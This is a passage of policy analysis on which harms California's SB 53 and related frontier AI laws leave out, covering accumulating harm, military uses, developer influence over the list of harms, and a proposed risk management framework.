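Political feasibility probably explains more of SB 53's wording than any of these arguments. Legislators narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Yet the committee had approved the bill 10 to 0 when its definition was broader, so there was no sign that most of its members wanted the narrower text. Newsom also signed SB 243 and AB 621 in 2025, which shows that legislators could regulate the first group separately. For the second group, feasibility describes the opposition more than it justifies leaving those harms out.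 Xinhua reports that AI companies are spending millions of dollars lobbying to block unfavorable legislation and influence politics.

### Arguments against it

Critics who worry about accumulating harm have a good case against the words "single incident". But restoring the July 2025 wording, which also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct", would still leave out most of the harms discussed here. Sixty suicides linked to one chatbot would not involve a listed kind of conduct, and a slow loss of political influence would cause no injury or property damage. To cover accumulating harm, legislators would have to change all three elements or create a separate duty that does not depend on casualties.

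Such a duty might suit dependence better than a catastrophe test would. Regulators could ask how many hospitals rely on a model and whether they could manage without it. The answers would be useful long before anything goes wrong, and finding them does not require forecasting social collapse. A duty about gradual disempowerment would be harder to write, because responsibility is spread across many developers, employers and governments, and regulators would learn little from any one company's assessment.

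Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that debate about foundation models has focused on hypothetical CBRN weapons and crowded out discussion of how armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets. They also warn that commercial models trained on personal data could help adversaries with the same tasks, and that using such models in military systems creates new ways to attack those systems. They suggest keeping military AI and personal data separate from commercial models.

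The third group supports much of this criticism. Military targeting and surveillance is the only harm on the list that has life-or-death consequences today and for which none of these laws places a duty on the developer. But removing the CBRN item from SB 53 would not change that, because the federal exclusion and the list of conduct keep military uses out. States also have little power to regulate the US armed forces, so California could not have done much about American targeting. The criticism applies better to Congress, which has that power. The FRONTIER Act keeps the same exclusion.

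Critics also object that developers have had too much influence over the choice of harms. The strongest example is the removal of human-directed cyberattacks after trade groups complained. Of the omitted harms, companies have the most obvious interest in keeping out the risk that their own leaders might misuse a powerful model. None of the state laws addresses this risk, while the EU Code at least mentions it. Developers' influence explains the other omissions less well. The state laws leave out automated research even though several leading companies chose to track it, and they leave out discrimination even though employers and software vendors already face lawsuits over it.

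*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that would leave developers much less discretion. A developer would start from the known risks in the research literature and could exclude one only if scientists agreed that it was negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. The developer would have to justify each exclusion in writing. Internal and outside testers would also look for dangers not already listed.

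Under this rule, a developer could hardly leave out manipulation, discrimination or self-harm, since there is already evidence for all three. It would also have to explain in writing why it thought its own leaders could not misuse its models. Assessments would be much longer, and a company that has to cover every risk may say very little of value about each. The rule would work best if developers could cover minor risks briefly and test in detail only for those that might be severe.
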